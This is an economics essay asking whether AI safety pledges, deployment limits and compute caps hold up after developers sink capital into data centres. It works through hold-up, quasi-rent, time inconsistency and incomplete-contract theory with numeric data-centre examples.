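# Do AI Safety and Compute Commitments Survive Once the Capital Is Sunk?

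## What is a commitment made before capital is sunk, and what would it mean for it to survive?

An AI developer agrees with its government to limit the computing power it uses to train models, then spends $10 billion on a data centre that fits within the limit. Two years later, either a foreign competitor has caught up and the developer asks for a higher limit, or an accident has alarmed the public and the government asks for a lower one.

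A commitment made before capital is sunk is a promise by a company or government about how it will build, train or release AI systems. It is made while the money for those systems is unspent and everyone can still withdraw without losing much money. Economists have studied the same situation for about half a century in mines, pipelines, power stations and toll roads. AI commitments are mostly about safety, so people who had no part in making them also have a stake in whether they last.

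### The order of events

Most theories of the problem assume the same timeline:

1. Agreement. The parties fix the terms, and with them the default terms, which apply if they later fail to agree on new ones.
2. Investment. One party, or several, spends money that it cannot get back.
3. New information. The parties learn something they did not know when they signed: the technology is more dangerous than they thought, or less, or more profitable, or a rival has moved.
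4. Renegotiation or breach. Someone wants different terms and asks for them, or ignores the old ones.
5. Operation. The data centre runs and the model goes into use, under whichever terms came out of step 4.

The order matters because the investment changes each party's outside option, meaning what it gets if it walks away. At the first step, the developer can build in another country, build something smaller, or keep its money. By the fourth step, it owns a very large data center in one place.

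### Which AI spending is sunk

Sunk capital is money already spent that the owner cannot recover by selling or reusing what it bought. If another operator would pay $4 billion for a data centre that cost $10 billion, then $6 billion is sunk. People often use "sunk" to cover two other properties as well, specificity and long life. An asset is specific if it is worth much more in one use, or with one partner, than anywhere else. Long life is also distinct from sunk cost. A lorry lasts for years, but little of its price is sunk because used lorries are easy to sell, while an advertising campaign is over in weeks and its whole cost is sunk. Specificity gives a partner bargaining power, and a long life leaves open whether a commitment will hold as managements and governments change.

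AI spending buys assets with different useful lives. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes the useful lives that Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave on its October 2026 earnings call: generally six years for servers and networking equipment, and seven to 40 years for data centres. The other entries here are rough judgments.

| Spending | Can the money come back? | Specific to a use or partner? | How long does it last? |
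|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and networking | In part, while other buyers want them | Slightly for general-purpose chips, more for one firm's own designs | About six years |
| Buildings | In part, through sale or a new tenant | Fixed to one place, with power and cooling for computing | Seven to 40 years |
| Power contracts | In part, if the buyer may resell the electricity | Often bound to one site and one supplier | The length of the contract, often ten years or more |
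| Training runs | No, the chip time and electricity are gone; the finished model may have a price | Closely, to the developer's own products and staff | Until better models replace the result, often about a year |

About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in that quarter went to servers and networking. So most of the money buys equipment that wears out within about six years, and a ten-year compute cap would outlast at least one full set of chips. Each time the chips need replacing, the developer regains some of the freedom it had before it first invested.

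How much of a data centre's cost is sunk also depends on who else is allowed to buy it. Moody's Ratings, the credit-rating agency, finds that customers have already reserved nearly all the AI memory that manufacturers will make in 2027 and 2028, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. A new grid connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs. A finished and connected site should therefore find a buyer easily at present, so less of its cost is sunk than one might expect of a fixed building. But this holds only while other companies are free to expand. A developer that is capped alone still has plenty of buyers for its surplus chips, but a cap on all developers removes those buyers when everyone has a surplus to sell, which turns recoverable spending into sunk spending.

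### How much money is at stake

Fitzgerald puts the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, and their plans for the full year at $720–740 billion. Most of this goes to AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*, though none of the four reports its AI spending in a way that shows the exact share.

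The companies have promised to spend more than they have already spent. Alphabet alone had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that had not yet started, according to its quarterly filing, as reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). A count published in Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي* puts the total for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle above $3 trillion, and payments on some of Meta's leases run for as long as 30 years. The total is loose because it includes content licences and some consumer hardware.

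A signed order of this kind is not yet sunk capital. The buyer may be able to cancel for a fee, transfer the capacity to someone else or renegotiate with the supplier, and only what it would lose by doing so is sunk. Spending plans are even easier to change than signed orders. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that 52% of fund managers in Bank of America's November survey expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a cut within six months.

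Whether a promise comes "before" capital is sunk therefore depends on which capital is meant. Fitzgerald counts more than $2 trillion in capital spending by the four companies over their lifetimes. A promise made in late 2026 comes after all of that spending but before most of the spending in 2027. He thinks another trillion dollars is likely that year unless the industry actually slows down.

The party that makes the commitment may also not be the one whose money is sunk. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Other investors own the rest, and Meta will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Alphabet has given $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment. Moody's expects the five large companies and CoreWeave, a firm that rents out AI chips, to spend over $800 billion in 2026,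 compared with the $644 billion of cash they generated after dividends in the year to June. It sees more of the risk moving to banks and private credit funds. By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially to sell shares to the public (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*). Lenders and shareholders can lose a great deal from a tighter limit, so a developer that would have accepted one on its own account may have to answer to them first.

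### Sunk capital and the sunk-cost fallacy

Sunk capital can affect a bargain without anyone making an error. This differs from the sunk-cost fallacy, which is the error of continuing with something because one has already spent money on it.

The $10 billion data centre in the earlier example has a resale value of $4 billion. Ignoring interest, it will earn $13 billion over its life after running costs under the agreed limit. The government now proposes a tighter limit that would reduce those earnings to $7 billion. Had it proposed this before construction, the developer would not have built, because $7 billion does not cover the $10 billion cost. After construction, a rational developer keeps operating, because $7 billion is more than the $4 billion it could get by selling, and the $10 billion is spent either way. A government that sees this can press for terms the developer would have refused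 before building, which economists call hold-up.

If a still harsher limit meant the data centre could earn only $3 billion, the developer should sell it for $4 billion. A manager who kept it running because the company had "already put in ten" would be committing the sunk-cost fallacy and losing $1 billion.

The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because a company that keeps a project for bad reasons looks much like one that keeps it for good reasons. In principle, they could be distinguished by comparing two data centres with equal prospects and equal resale values, one of which cost twice as much to build because of delays. Rational owners would bargain identically over both, while owners committing the sunk-cost fallacy would fight harder for the more expensive one.

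### Three kinds of commitment

A safety pledge is a developer's promise about testing, safeguards, pauses or resources for safety, made to the public and sometimes also to governments, customers or its own staff. Usually nobody can enforce it in court, although a regulator may step in if it misleads customers or investors. Otherwise, the pressure to keep it comes from staff who may resign, customers who may leave and legislators who may decide that promises are not enough.

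On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) wrote that they had yet to agree on what "slow" and oversight meant. Until they do, it is hard to say what would count as breaking or even loosening the pledge.

A deployment limit restricts a model's release, who may use it, or what they may use it for. A regulator or court can enforce the limit if the developer is bound by a law or licence, or by a contract with a customer or business partner. A limit that the developer adopts only as company policy has no more force than a safety pledge. The capital most exposed to a deployment limit is the money spent on training, since the developer cannot recover it from a model that nobody may use.

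A compute cap limits the computing power that a party may own or use to train or run models, and therefore limits its chips, buildings and power contracts. A developer can commit to its government to stay under a cap, and the government can inspect and fine it. Governments can also make this commitment to each other. No court can compel a great power to switch off its data centres, so a cap between states depends on what each can see of the other's computing power and on what each would do if the other cheated.

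### Changing a commitment and breaking it

Suppose the developer in the opening example wants to use 50% more computing power. If it offers the government something in return, such as resident inspectors, and the government accepts, the two have renegotiated the commitment. If it announces a new limit on its own authority, that is unilateral revision, which is open to a company that wrote its own pledge or a legislature that wrote its own statute. If it exceeds the limit while the limit is still in force, it has breached the commitment.

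These categories can be hard to tell apart. A government may consent to a higher limit only because the developer has threatened to exceed it anyway, and the signed amendment will not mention the threat. A developer may also rewrite its pledge a week before doing what the old version forbade. Formally this is a revision, but anyone who relied on the old version is about as badly off as after a breach. Dates help distinguish such cases, because a revision made long before the conduct it permits, with published reasons, gives other people time to object.

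Some apparent changes to a commitment neither revise nor breach it, because the original promise already allowed for them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a slower pace, but only by as much as American companies' lead over Chinese projects allows. If that lead vanished and Anthropic sped up again, it would be applying this condition. But Anthropic would be among those judging whether the lead had vanished, and it would be the company with the most to gain from saying so.

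### Three senses of survival

Literal survival is the most demanding sense. The original words and numbers remain in force, and the parties keep to them.

A commitment survives as the default when the parties change its terms, but the old terms would have applied had they failed to agree. The old terms then affect how much the developer must give up to get the change. Suppose the cap is 100 units and the developer wants 150. The extra 50 are worth $2 billion to the developer, and the government would want at least $500 million, in money or in safeguards, to accept the added risk. If the cap would still bind without a deal, the two can settle anywhere between those figures. If the developer can exceed the cap with impunity, it gives up nothing. The new figure is 150 in both cases, so an outsider has to look at what the developer gave up to know whether the old cap still constrained it.

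Survival of purpose means that the new terms, however different, still do what the old ones were meant to do. If a cap was meant to give regulators time to test each new generation of models, its purpose survives when a later agreement drops the cap but requires those tests before training continues.

A commitment can survive as written but no longer achieve its purpose. Fitzgerald quotes Meta as saying it expects to make its AI model, Muse, more than ten times as cost-efficient to run within a year. If most of that gain comes from using less computing power per task, a cap on the computing power for running models would allow roughly ten times as much use by the end of the year, without any change to its wording. The cap would then be of little use to anyone who wanted to limit how widely the model was used.

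A changed term is not always a failure, partly because the parties sign an incomplete contract, one that does not cover every circumstance or that relies on facts no court can verify. They do so because nobody can list in advance what AI systems will do in three years. Some limits will turn out too strict, others too lax, and some will use a unit of measurement that no longer means much. Parties who knew they could never correct such mistakes would probably agree to less.

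Survival of purpose is also the easiest sense to abuse, since a company that drops an inconvenient promise can nearly always claim that the replacement serves the same purpose better. It helps to ask what new information prompted the change. If tests have shown that a safeguard works, a looser limit may still serve the original purpose. If the only news is that expensive chips are standing idle, the limit has become more expensive but the risk hasn't changed. The developer and the government may still have reason to renegotiate, and both may benefit. But most of the people who bear the risk of an accident have no part in that negotiation, and they can end up worse off even when both signatories gain.

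## What does sunk capital change for each side?

Economists analyzed hold-up between private firms before they applied it to governments, and the private case is simpler. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, give the example of a printing press whose owner installs it for one publisher at an agreed $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and its purchase price, spread over its life, is $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even. If the owner moved the press elsewhere, it would earn the equivalent of $1,000 a day.

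The installed press earns $4,000 a day after running costs. Of this, $3,000 is quasi-rent, the amount by which an asset's operating surplus exceeds what the asset would earn in its next best use. If nobody else at that site wanted printing, the publisher could cut its payment to just above $2,500 a day, and the owner would still do better to accept than to move the press. A second publisher willing to pay $3,500 at the same site gives the owner some protection, because the first can then take only about $2,000 before the owner switches customers.

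The publisher is vulnerable too. A newspaper that cannot print tonight loses a lot of money, so the press owner can claim the press has broken down, or threaten to take it away, and ask for more than $5,500. The threat may work even when it is illegal, because the newspaper would lose money while the court considered the case. Klein and colleagues note that newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait and can use a press anywhere in the country, generally do not.

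Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, traces the problem to asset specificity. An asset may be specific because of its location, because its owner designed it or added capacity for one customer, or because its staff have learned one customer's business. Many bidders may compete before the investment, but afterwards only two parties remain, and each can hurt the other. Williamson thinks most people do what they say most of the time, but he expects trouble when an event the contract does not cover raises the stakes. A dangerous new capability in an AI model or a rival's sudden advance would be such an event.

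In a laboratory game that Hoppe and Schmitz ran with human subjects, a seller could spend 8 to raise a product's value to one buyer from 10 to 22, and then the buyer named a price. A purely self-interested buyer would offer almost nothing, so a seller who foresaw this would not invest. Yet without a contract, sellers invested in 22 of 53 pairs. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests the same problem on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with each model told to maximise its side's profit. No seller invested in any of the 288 games without a contract. Asked separately what they would pay for the improved product, none of the buyer models offered more than 1. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, the game matches the textbook case, so the models may have been repeating a textbook answer. The human result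 shows that hold-up is a risk rather than a certainty, but a board deciding whether to spend billions of dollars probably has less reason to count on goodwill.

### The data-centre example

The $10 billion data centre described earlier shows what changes when one of the parties is a government. In units of $100 million, it costs 100, resells for 40 and earns an operating surplus (revenue minus running costs) of 130 under the agreed compute cap, or 180 without it. The public gains 30 from the service. The expected harm to the public from accidents and misuse is 20 with the cap and 80 without it. In this example, the government cares only about the public's gains and losses.

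| Outcome | Developer, before building | Developer, after building | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data centre | 0 | 40, from resale | 0 |
| Data centre under the cap | 30 | 130 | 10 |
| Data centre without the cap | 80 | 180 | −50 |

Before construction, both sides prefer a capped data centre to none. The developer would gain more from an uncapped one, but the public would rather have no data centre than an uncapped one, so it will consent only if it believes the cap will hold. If the public refuses, the developer loses the 30 it could have made, so the developer also has a reason to want a cap that it cannot escape later.

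In this example, lifting the cap is worth 50 to the developer both before and after it spends the money. Before building, lifting the cap would raise its profit from 30 to 80. After building, lifting it would raise the operating surplus from 130 to 180. The construction cost is the same with and without the cap, so it does not affect the gain. The public would lose 60 in either case. As long as the cap binds, the developer will pay at most 50 to remove it and the public will want at least 60, so they have no deal to make.

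Construction does change the developer's outside option. Before building, the developer would give up a profit of 30 by leaving. After building, it would give up 90, its quasi-rent, because it earns 130 under the cap and would get 40 by selling. The government could take nearly all of that 90, through a levy or a tighter limit, and the developer would still do better to stay than to sell.

The second publisher gave the press owner some protection, but a second tenant would not protect the developer in the same way, because a cap or levy on the site would also apply to the new tenant. The developer's protection comes from buyers outside the cap. If other countries adopted the same cap and the resale value fell to 15, the quasi-rent would rise from 90 to 115.

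The developer can protect itself by making its investment less specific. For example, it might pay 10 more for general-purpose chips that would raise the resale value from 40 to 70. That would reduce its profit under the cap from 30 to 20, but also reduce its quasi-rent from 90 to 60. Williamson also treats specificity as something designers can partly choose, usually with some loss of performance.

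### When can the public threaten to close the site?

Suppose the developer ignores the cap once the data centre is running, and the government's only remedy is to close the site. If the public loses only the service when the site closes, it gets 0 from closure and −50 from tolerating the breach, so the government will close the site. A developer that expects this will obey, because it would rather earn 130 than sell for 40.

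If hospitals, banks and other firms have come to depend on the service, closing the site might cause disruption that lowers the public's payoff by 60. Closure then leaves the public at −60, which is worse than tolerating the breach at −50, so the developer can ignore the threat of closure.

The government may still get the computing power back under the cap, but it will have to pay the developer to return to the old limit. The developer would want at least 50, and the public would pay up to 60. The public would then have paid for a limit the developer had already agreed to, and would end up between −40 and −50 instead of at 10, even though the cap would appear to have survived. If the public had foreseen this, it would have refused the data centre.

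A backup supplier could prevent this. If another company stood ready to take over the essential services, cutting the cost of disruption from 60 to 20, the public would again prefer closure to a breach. The backup would be worth having if it cost the public less than 10, which is all the public gains from the capped data centre. Klein and colleagues predict that a newspaper publisher may, for the same reason, keep standby presses it would not otherwise need. They count this spending as a real cost of hold-up, which the parties bear even if nobody makes a threat.

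Closure is also a weak threat against a developer that is obeying the cap. The public gains 10 from the compliant data centre, so closing it would leave the public worse off even if closure caused no disruption. The developer faces pressure to accept tighter terms because the government can tax the site or change its rules while it keeps running.

### Idle capacity and debt

The developer's gain from lifting the cap stays at 50 because the data centre can do the extra work without any further spending. If the extra work instead required chips costing another 20, a developer that had not bought them would gain only 30 from lifting the cap, while one that had already bought them and could not resell them would gain 50. In this case sunk capital does increase the pressure for looser terms, because it was spent on the activity that the cap forbids.

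Idle chips also make a breach faster. A developer that has built only what the cap allows must order and install more equipment and find more electricity before it can go far over the cap, which may give the government months or years to notice. A developer with idle chips and enough power can start a larger training run as soon as its managers approve it. The developer may hold spare capacity for honest reasons, such as long delivery times, but the government still has less time to react.

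Debt changes the gain from lifting the cap when the developer cannot cover its payments out of its capped income. Otherwise, the developer owes the same fixed payments with or without the cap, so the debt, like the construction cost, does not affect that gain. Suppose the lenders expected the cap to be lifted and lent enough to be owed 150. Under the cap, the data centre earns 130 and the developer goes bankrupt. If the bankruptcy wastes 25 on legal costs and lost customers, the lenders recover 105 and the owners get nothing. Without the cap, the lenders receive their 150 and the owners keep 30. Lifting the cap is then worth 75 to owners and lenders together, which is more than the public's loss of 60. A cap that would have survived renegotiation may therefore be lifted because investors lent money expecting that.

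A government need not accept this argument without question. The lenders could agree to take 130 instead of 150, and the developer would avoid bankruptcy with the cap in place. Similarly, the publisher in the printing-press example might say that business is bad and ask for a lower rent, and the press owner would find it hard to tell whether this was true. A bankruptcy would also probably hurt the managers most, and they are the ones negotiating with the government.

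Shareholders can add similar pressure even when a company has no debt. If investors have priced its shares on the expectation that all of its chips will be busy, its managers may lose pay or their jobs when some sit idle, even though the chips cost the same either way. The managers would therefore give up more for a looser limit, though the company as a whole would not necessarily gain more from one.

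### Governments that change their minds

A government may want to tighten a limit after construction even if its aims have not changed and it has learned nothing new. The stricter limit described earlier cuts the data centre's surplus from 130 to 70, which the developer would accept after construction but not before. Suppose that it would also cut the expected harm from 20 to 5, without making the service less useful to the public. Imposing it after construction would raise the public's gain from 10 to 25, but announcing it beforehand would leave the public with no gain, because the developer would not build. The government therefore does best to promise the looser limit and impose the stricter one once the developer has built, but a developer that expects this will not build.

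Economists call this time inconsistency: the best plan at the start stops being the best choice once other people have acted on it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that it can arise even when everyone agrees on the aims of policy and the government understands the effects of its decisions. In their two-period model, π₁ and π₂ are the government's policies, x₁ and x₂ are the decisions of private people and firms, and S is the benefit to society. People choose x₁ partly on the basis of what they expect π₂ to be. A government that waits until the second period will choose π₂ so that

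(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that could settle π₂ at the start would add another term to the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

This term is the effect of the expected later policy on people's early decisions, multiplied by what that effect is worth to society. In the data-centre example, x₁ is the decision to build and π₂ is the limit that applies afterwards. Once the building exists, the limit can no longer affect the decision to build it, so a government choosing the limit at that point leaves the term out. Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymaker is not being short-sighted, since it may correctly weigh every future consequence of its decision. But nothing makes it consider how people's expectations of that decision affected what they did earlier.

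In one of their two examples, sunk investment leads a government to protect the investors, and in the other it gives the government a reason not to. In the first, the government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. But people know that if enough of them build there, the government will put up dams and levees to protect them, so they build and it does. In the second, an inventor has already paid for the research behind a new product. Society would now gain most by refusing a patent and letting everyone copy the product, but few people would invent anything if they expected that.

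Commitments about AI can resemble either example. Customers who reorganise their work around a data centre are like the people on the flood plain, because the government becomes more willing to accommodate the data centre once they depend on it. One customer would have little effect, but thousands might push the cost of disruption above 50. A finished AI model is more like the invention, because the developer has already paid for the training and the model will keep working even if the government cuts its owner's profit.

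### Regulators and owners of long-lived plant

Public utilities have long faced this problem. *Fragile Commitments and the Regulatory Process* (Blackmon and Zeckhauser, 1992) describes regulators who want companies to build power plants and then face pressure from consumers to keep prices low. American law protects the companies from outright seizure, but a regulator can still judge part of the spending imprudent and bar the company from recovering it from customers. An American government estimate put such losses on nuclear plants at $2–3 billion by 1987 and projected that they would reach $5–6 billion, about 6% of what utilities had invested in nuclear plants since 1974. Regulators can also allow a lower rate of profit without rejecting any particular cost. Blackmon and Zeckhauser calculate that utilities earned less than 2% a year after inflation on new investment between 1974 and 1987.

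These figures do not show how much of the loss was hold-up. Some of the spending on nuclear plants may have been imprudent, and a regulator that refused to pay for it would have been applying the agreed terms. From outside, investors cannot tell such a refusal from hold-up. Similarly, a safety regulator may tighten a limit because it has new evidence of danger or because it knows a developer can no longer leave, and outsiders cannot tell which.

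Blackmon and Zeckhauser measure the quasi-rent as the cost of building a plant minus its scrap value. For the data centre this would be 60 rather than 90, because it excludes the 30 of profit that the developer expected under the cap. If a government tightens the terms and takes less than 30, the developer still makes a profit and would have built even under the new terms. If the government takes between 30 and 90, the developer keeps operating but regrets building, and other developers who see this are likely to stay away.

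For this reason, Blackmon and Zeckhauser argue that even a regulator who cares only about consumers should want to bind itself to repay investors. They find that the strongest restraint on regulators has historically been their need for further investment. A safety regulator may be less restrained, because it may not want more data centres built. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a safety standard binding both an AI developer and a firm that adapts its model can benefit both. However, the paper assumes that the two firms agree how to share revenue before either invests, which avoids hold-up.

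### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon described a similar shift of power between foreign companies and the countries that host them, which he called the obsolescing bargain. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) traces the idea to Vernon's 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*, where he applied it to natural resources. A mining company can choose among several countries before it invests, so a government offers it generous terms. Once the mine is open, the company cannot move it, and the government asks for higher taxes or a share of the ownership.

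Sunk capital is only part of his explanation. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) says that the host country may also learn to run the business itself, and that a mine that turns out to be very profitable makes the original terms look too generous. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Anaconda received no compensation. Kennecott, also American, had built alliances in Chile and abroad, and recovered nearly the full value of its investment. Both had sunk their capital in Chilean copper, so political support must explain at least some of the difference.

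The pattern is weaker outside mining and oil. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. He found that relative power explained the terms companies and governments reached, but that manufacturers did not generally lose power over time as mining companies did. Eden and colleagues report that foreign carmakers in Mexico even gained power after they arrived. Local suppliers and dealers came to depend on them, and the government still wanted the new technology they promised to bring.

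A data centre is like the mine in that its building and power supply stay where they are, and like the car factory in that the developer has to keep replacing the chips and the models. A developer that keeps supplying better models gives the government a reason to treat it well. But the promise of better models may not persuade a government that mainly wants to slow AI development. The developer would then have to rely on the customers and local businesses that would suffer if it left.

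### Refusing to invest

Companies can also gain power over a regulator by not investing. *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* (Gersbach and Glazer, 1999) considers environmental rules that work only if firms first buy equipment to reduce their pollution. If the firms don't buy it, the cost of obeying the rule stays high, and the regulator may have to withdraw the rule. A firm that foresees this has a reason not to invest, even if the equipment would be worth buying if the rule were certain to last.

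Gersbach and Glazer show that a tax on emissions may not solve the problem if it is the government's only tool, since the government can drop a tax just as it can drop a rule. Tradeable permits can solve it, plausibly because they break up the firms' shared interest in refusing to invest. A firm that cuts its pollution can sell permits to those that have not, so it can gain from investing when others refuse. In the model, every firm may end up investing without any permits being traded, so an absence of trading does not mean that the scheme has failed.

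A compute cap could run into the same difficulty if it relied on developers installing meters in their data centres. Suppose a developer puts off the work until the cap is due to start. The government cannot check compliance, and it may prefer to postpone the cap if closure would cause disruption costing 60. The developer has sunk a great deal of capital in its business and almost none in compliance, which is the worst combination for the government. The government could avoid this by requiring working meters before the site opens, when it can still refuse permission without disrupting customers.

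### When does sunk capital favour looser terms?

Much depends on whether the government can penalize a breach without closing the site. If it can collect a fine of more than 50 for exceeding the cap, the developer gains nothing from a breach and customers keep their service. But a government strong enough to collect that fine could probably also collect a levy of 50 from a developer that had kept its word. The power that protects the public from looser terms often also exposes the developer to tighter ones, so strengthening the government does not by itself make the original terms safer. That also requires limits on the government, such as a contract that a court will enforce against it.

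Sunk capital makes a commitment more likely to loosen when closing the site would hurt the public more than a breach would and the government has no milder penalty. The pressure to loosen is greater if chips sit idle or the developer has debts it can repay only by exceeding the cap. Sunk capital makes a commitment more likely to tighten when the government can tax the site or change its rules while it keeps running, the owner has few other places to sell the equipment, and the government does not much want the developer's next investment.

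The same data centre may pass from one condition to the other. When it opens, few customers depend on it and nearly all of its earnings are still to come, so the developer has the most to fear from a tighter limit. As more customers come to rely on it, closing it would cause more disruption. If the harm from a breach is spread evenly over the site's life, the harm still to come also shrinks. Halfway through, tolerating a breach for the remaining years would do the public 25 in harm, down from 50 at the opening. Disruption of 30 would not have stopped the government from closing the site in its first year, but by the halfway point it would be enough to let the developer ignore the cap.

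## Can an enforceable contract protect the original terms?

A contract that a court will enforce against both sides addresses both dangers of sunk capital. The developer has to pay if it exceeds the compute cap, and the government has to pay if it lowers the cap after the data centre is built. But a court acts only when somebody complains, and neither side will complain about a change that both have accepted. The two sides can therefore still change the terms together, and new information will often give them a reason to.

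### What good and bad news are worth

In the data-centre example, still in units of $100 million, the public gains 30 from the service and expects harm of 20 with the cap or 80 without it. These harm figures are averages, because nobody knew at signing how dangerous the models would be. Suppose that tests after construction reveal the danger, and that the news is bad with probability one third and good otherwise. The two sides can now also consider a tighter cap.

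| Limit | Developer's surplus | Harm after good news | Harm after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 180 | 30 | 180 |
| Original cap | 130 | 5 | 50 |
| Tighter cap | 100 | 5 at most | 5 |

Before the news arrives, the developer and the public have no mutually beneficial deal to make. If the news is good, lifting the cap increases the developer's earnings by 50 and the public's losses by 25, for a joint gain of 25. If the news is bad, tightening the cap reduces the developer's earnings by 30 and the public's losses by 45, for a joint gain of 15.

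The size of the payment depends on how the two sides bargain, and Schmitz (2001), in *The Hold-Up Problem and Incomplete Contracts*, a survey of the theory, notes that no accepted theory predicts which bargaining game people will play. A common assumption is that each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of the joint gain. Under that assumption, the developer pays the government 37.5 after good news, of which 25 covers the public's loss and 12.5 is the government's share of the gain. After bad news, the government happens to pay the developer the same amount, of which 30 covers the developer's lost surplus and 7.5 is its share of the gain. Averaged over both kinds of news, the developer's profit rises from 30 to about 41, and the public's gain rises from 10 to about 21.

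The original cap is gone in both cases, but it survives as the default from which both sides measure their gains and losses. Suppose instead that the developer could ignore the cap and the government had no power to close the site. After good news, the developer would lift the cap without paying anything. After bad news, the government would bargain from a harm of 180. Moving to the tighter cap would cost the developer 80 and spare the public 175, so under an equal split the government would pay 127.5. The data centre would run as before in both cases, but the tighter cap would cost the public $12.75 billion instead of $3.75 billion.

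These sums count only the developer and the public that the government represents. If lifting the cap after good news also caused 30 of harm in other countries, the developer and the government would still lift it for their joint gain of 25, and the world would lose 5 overall.

### When nobody may pay

A government may be unable to accept or make such payments. Taking $3.75 billion to permit a risk looks like selling safety, and paying $3.75 billion to a rich company needs a legislature's approval. Without payments, the government refuses to lift the cap after good news, because the public would lose 25 without compensation. The developer refuses a tighter cap after bad news, because it would lose 30. The original cap therefore stays in force either way. After good news, the two sides together forgo 25, and after bad news, the public suffers 45 of harm that the tighter cap would have prevented.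 If a cap has stood unchanged for years, it may still suit everyone, or the parties may have had no way to pay each other to change it.

Non-monetary concessions can sometimes break the deadlock. After good news, the developer might offer safeguards that cost it 20 and cut the harm of uncapped operation from 30 to 4. It would still gain 30 from lifting the cap, and the public would be slightly better off than under the cap. Agreement is harder after bad news, because the government must offer something other than money that the developer values at more than 30. Help with permits for the next data centre might be enough, but the bad news may have left the government unwilling to see another one built.

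### Why not write the news into the contract?

The two sides could avoid this bargaining by agreeing on the changes at the start. For example, the contract might lift the cap after good news in return for a payment of 10, and tighten it after bad news without payment. On average, this would leave the public better off by 5 and the developer by about 17, compared with keeping the cap unchanged. But a court could enforce these terms only if it could tell whether the news was good or bad.

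Verification is the central difficulty in the theory of incomplete contracts. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1988) assumes that the parties cannot describe the possible states of the world precisely enough for an outsider to verify later which one has occurred, even though the parties themselves may know. For example, a developer and a regulator who have worked together on tests for two years may agree in private that a model is dangerous, but a judge would hear two sets of experts disagree about what the tests mean, and some of the evidence would be secret.

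*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares contracts with the reward functions engineers give AI systems, and gives other reasons why contracts have gaps. Drafters overlook things, or decide that working out every case would cost more than it is worth. They may leave out a term because proving a breach would require expensive evidence, or because they plan to renegotiate once they know more. A party may also leave a gap strategically, keeping quiet about a known problem because asking for a term to cover it would reveal the problem and make the contract worth less to that party. A developer that suspects its next model will be dangerous has this reason not to propose a clause about dangerous models.

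Courts fill some of the gaps in a contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker who is paid only to carry boxes across a room and who walks around a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she knows that a court, an employer or her own conscience would count breaking one against her. A court could probably infer in the same way that a developer under a compute cap may not move the excess work to a subsidiary. The court would have much less shared practice to draw on if a new training method got the same results from half the computing power.

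Private knowledge also makes renegotiation harder. The split of 37.5 assumes that both sides know the news. If only the developer knows it, the government can't infer it from a request to lift the cap, because the developer would gain 50 whether the news was good or bad. The government can judge an offer only against the average loss of 60. The developer would pay at most 50, so the government refuses, and the parties lose the 25 they could have shared after good news. Schmitz reports that, as Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983, usually no voluntary bargaining procedure leads to every worthwhile trade when each side privately knows its own costs or benefits. Bargaining is more likely to succeed if the parties agree on the procedure before they learn their private information, which is an argument for settling at signing how they will later discuss the cap.

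### Can the court ask the parties what they know?

Maskin and Tirole argued in 1999 that the difficulty of describing future events often does not matter. If the parties can foresee what each possible outcome would be worth to them, a suitably designed contract can make them reveal afterwards which one occurred. Schmitz describes a simple contract of this kind, in which the buyer and seller report separately to the court and trade only if their reports match.

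For the data centre, the developer and the government would each report whether the news was good. If the reports matched, the cap would move as planned, with the payment of 10 after good news. If they differed, the site would close, leaving the developer with 40 from resale and the public with nothing. Both would be worse off than under any outcome of the plan, so each side does best to tell the truth if it expects the other to. They could also both tell the same lie, but economists have designed more complex procedures that leave truth-telling as the only stable result.

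The procedure fails because nobody believes that the data centre will be closed if the reports differ. Both sides would rather keep it running, so they have every reason to cancel the closure and bargain. Suppose the news is good but the government reports that it is bad. Together, the two sides gain 140 more from running the site without a cap than from closing it. If they split that equally, the public gets 70, compared with 10 from an honest report, so the government does better by lying.

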